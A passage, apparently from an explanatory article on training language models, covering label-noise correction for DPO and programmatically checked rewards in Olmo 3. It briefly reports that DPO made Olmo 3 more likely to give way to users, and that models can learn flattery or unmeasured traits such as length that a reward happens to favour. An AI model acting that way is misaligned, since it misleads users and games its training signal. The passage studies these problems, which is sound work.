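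Xia and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with a 125-million-parameter model. They flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random, then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. Ordinary DPO on this mixture beat the starting model in 83.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 93.3 per cent for the corrected version and 96.1 per cent for DPO on entirely correct labels. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels that stood in for human ones. The experiment confirms that the correction can recover lost performance, but because the errors were random, it doesn't test the method on a judge that favours length or confidence.

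The number of human labels needed depends on how often the judge disagrees with the trusted labellers. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, a judge that disagrees with the labellers on 10 per cent of pairs needs about a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40 per cent, for the same contribution to the error. The human-labelled pairs must also include answers like those in the larger dataset.

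The same subtraction would work for an RLHF reward model, whose loss has the same form. It would be less useful for direct SLiC-HF, because confident answers still have the majority after the correction.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, including most of those in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, the developer can replace preferences with automatic checks. If a user suggests the wrong answer to a sum, a checker gives no reward for agreeing, however much people might have liked the reply. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours a wrong answer, the fault lies in the specification. The developer can find and correct that fault without working out what labellers meant.

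This approach works only where someone can write the rule. No program can determine whether a condolence message is too cheerful, how much detail a beginner needs or whether a user's moral judgement deserves support. In Olmo 3's final stage, a language model still judges open-ended chat, so that part of the reward can carry that model's biases.

Even on suitable tasks, a checker corrects only what it measures. A rule that checks only the final number neither rewards nor penalises flattery in the explanation, so a habit learned from preference labels may survive. DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to give way to users, and the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect on that behaviour. A checker can also indirectly favour a trait it does not measure. If longer solutions are correct more often, training will tend to make solutions longer.

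Checkable rewards work most directly with reinforcement learning, because PPO or GRPO can use them in place of a reward model's score. A developer can also pair an answer that passes the check with one that fails and train on the pair with DPO or SLiC-HF. The label then records correctness instead of anyone's preference, but the two answers may differ in many other ways, and the loss doesn't separate correctness from those other differences.
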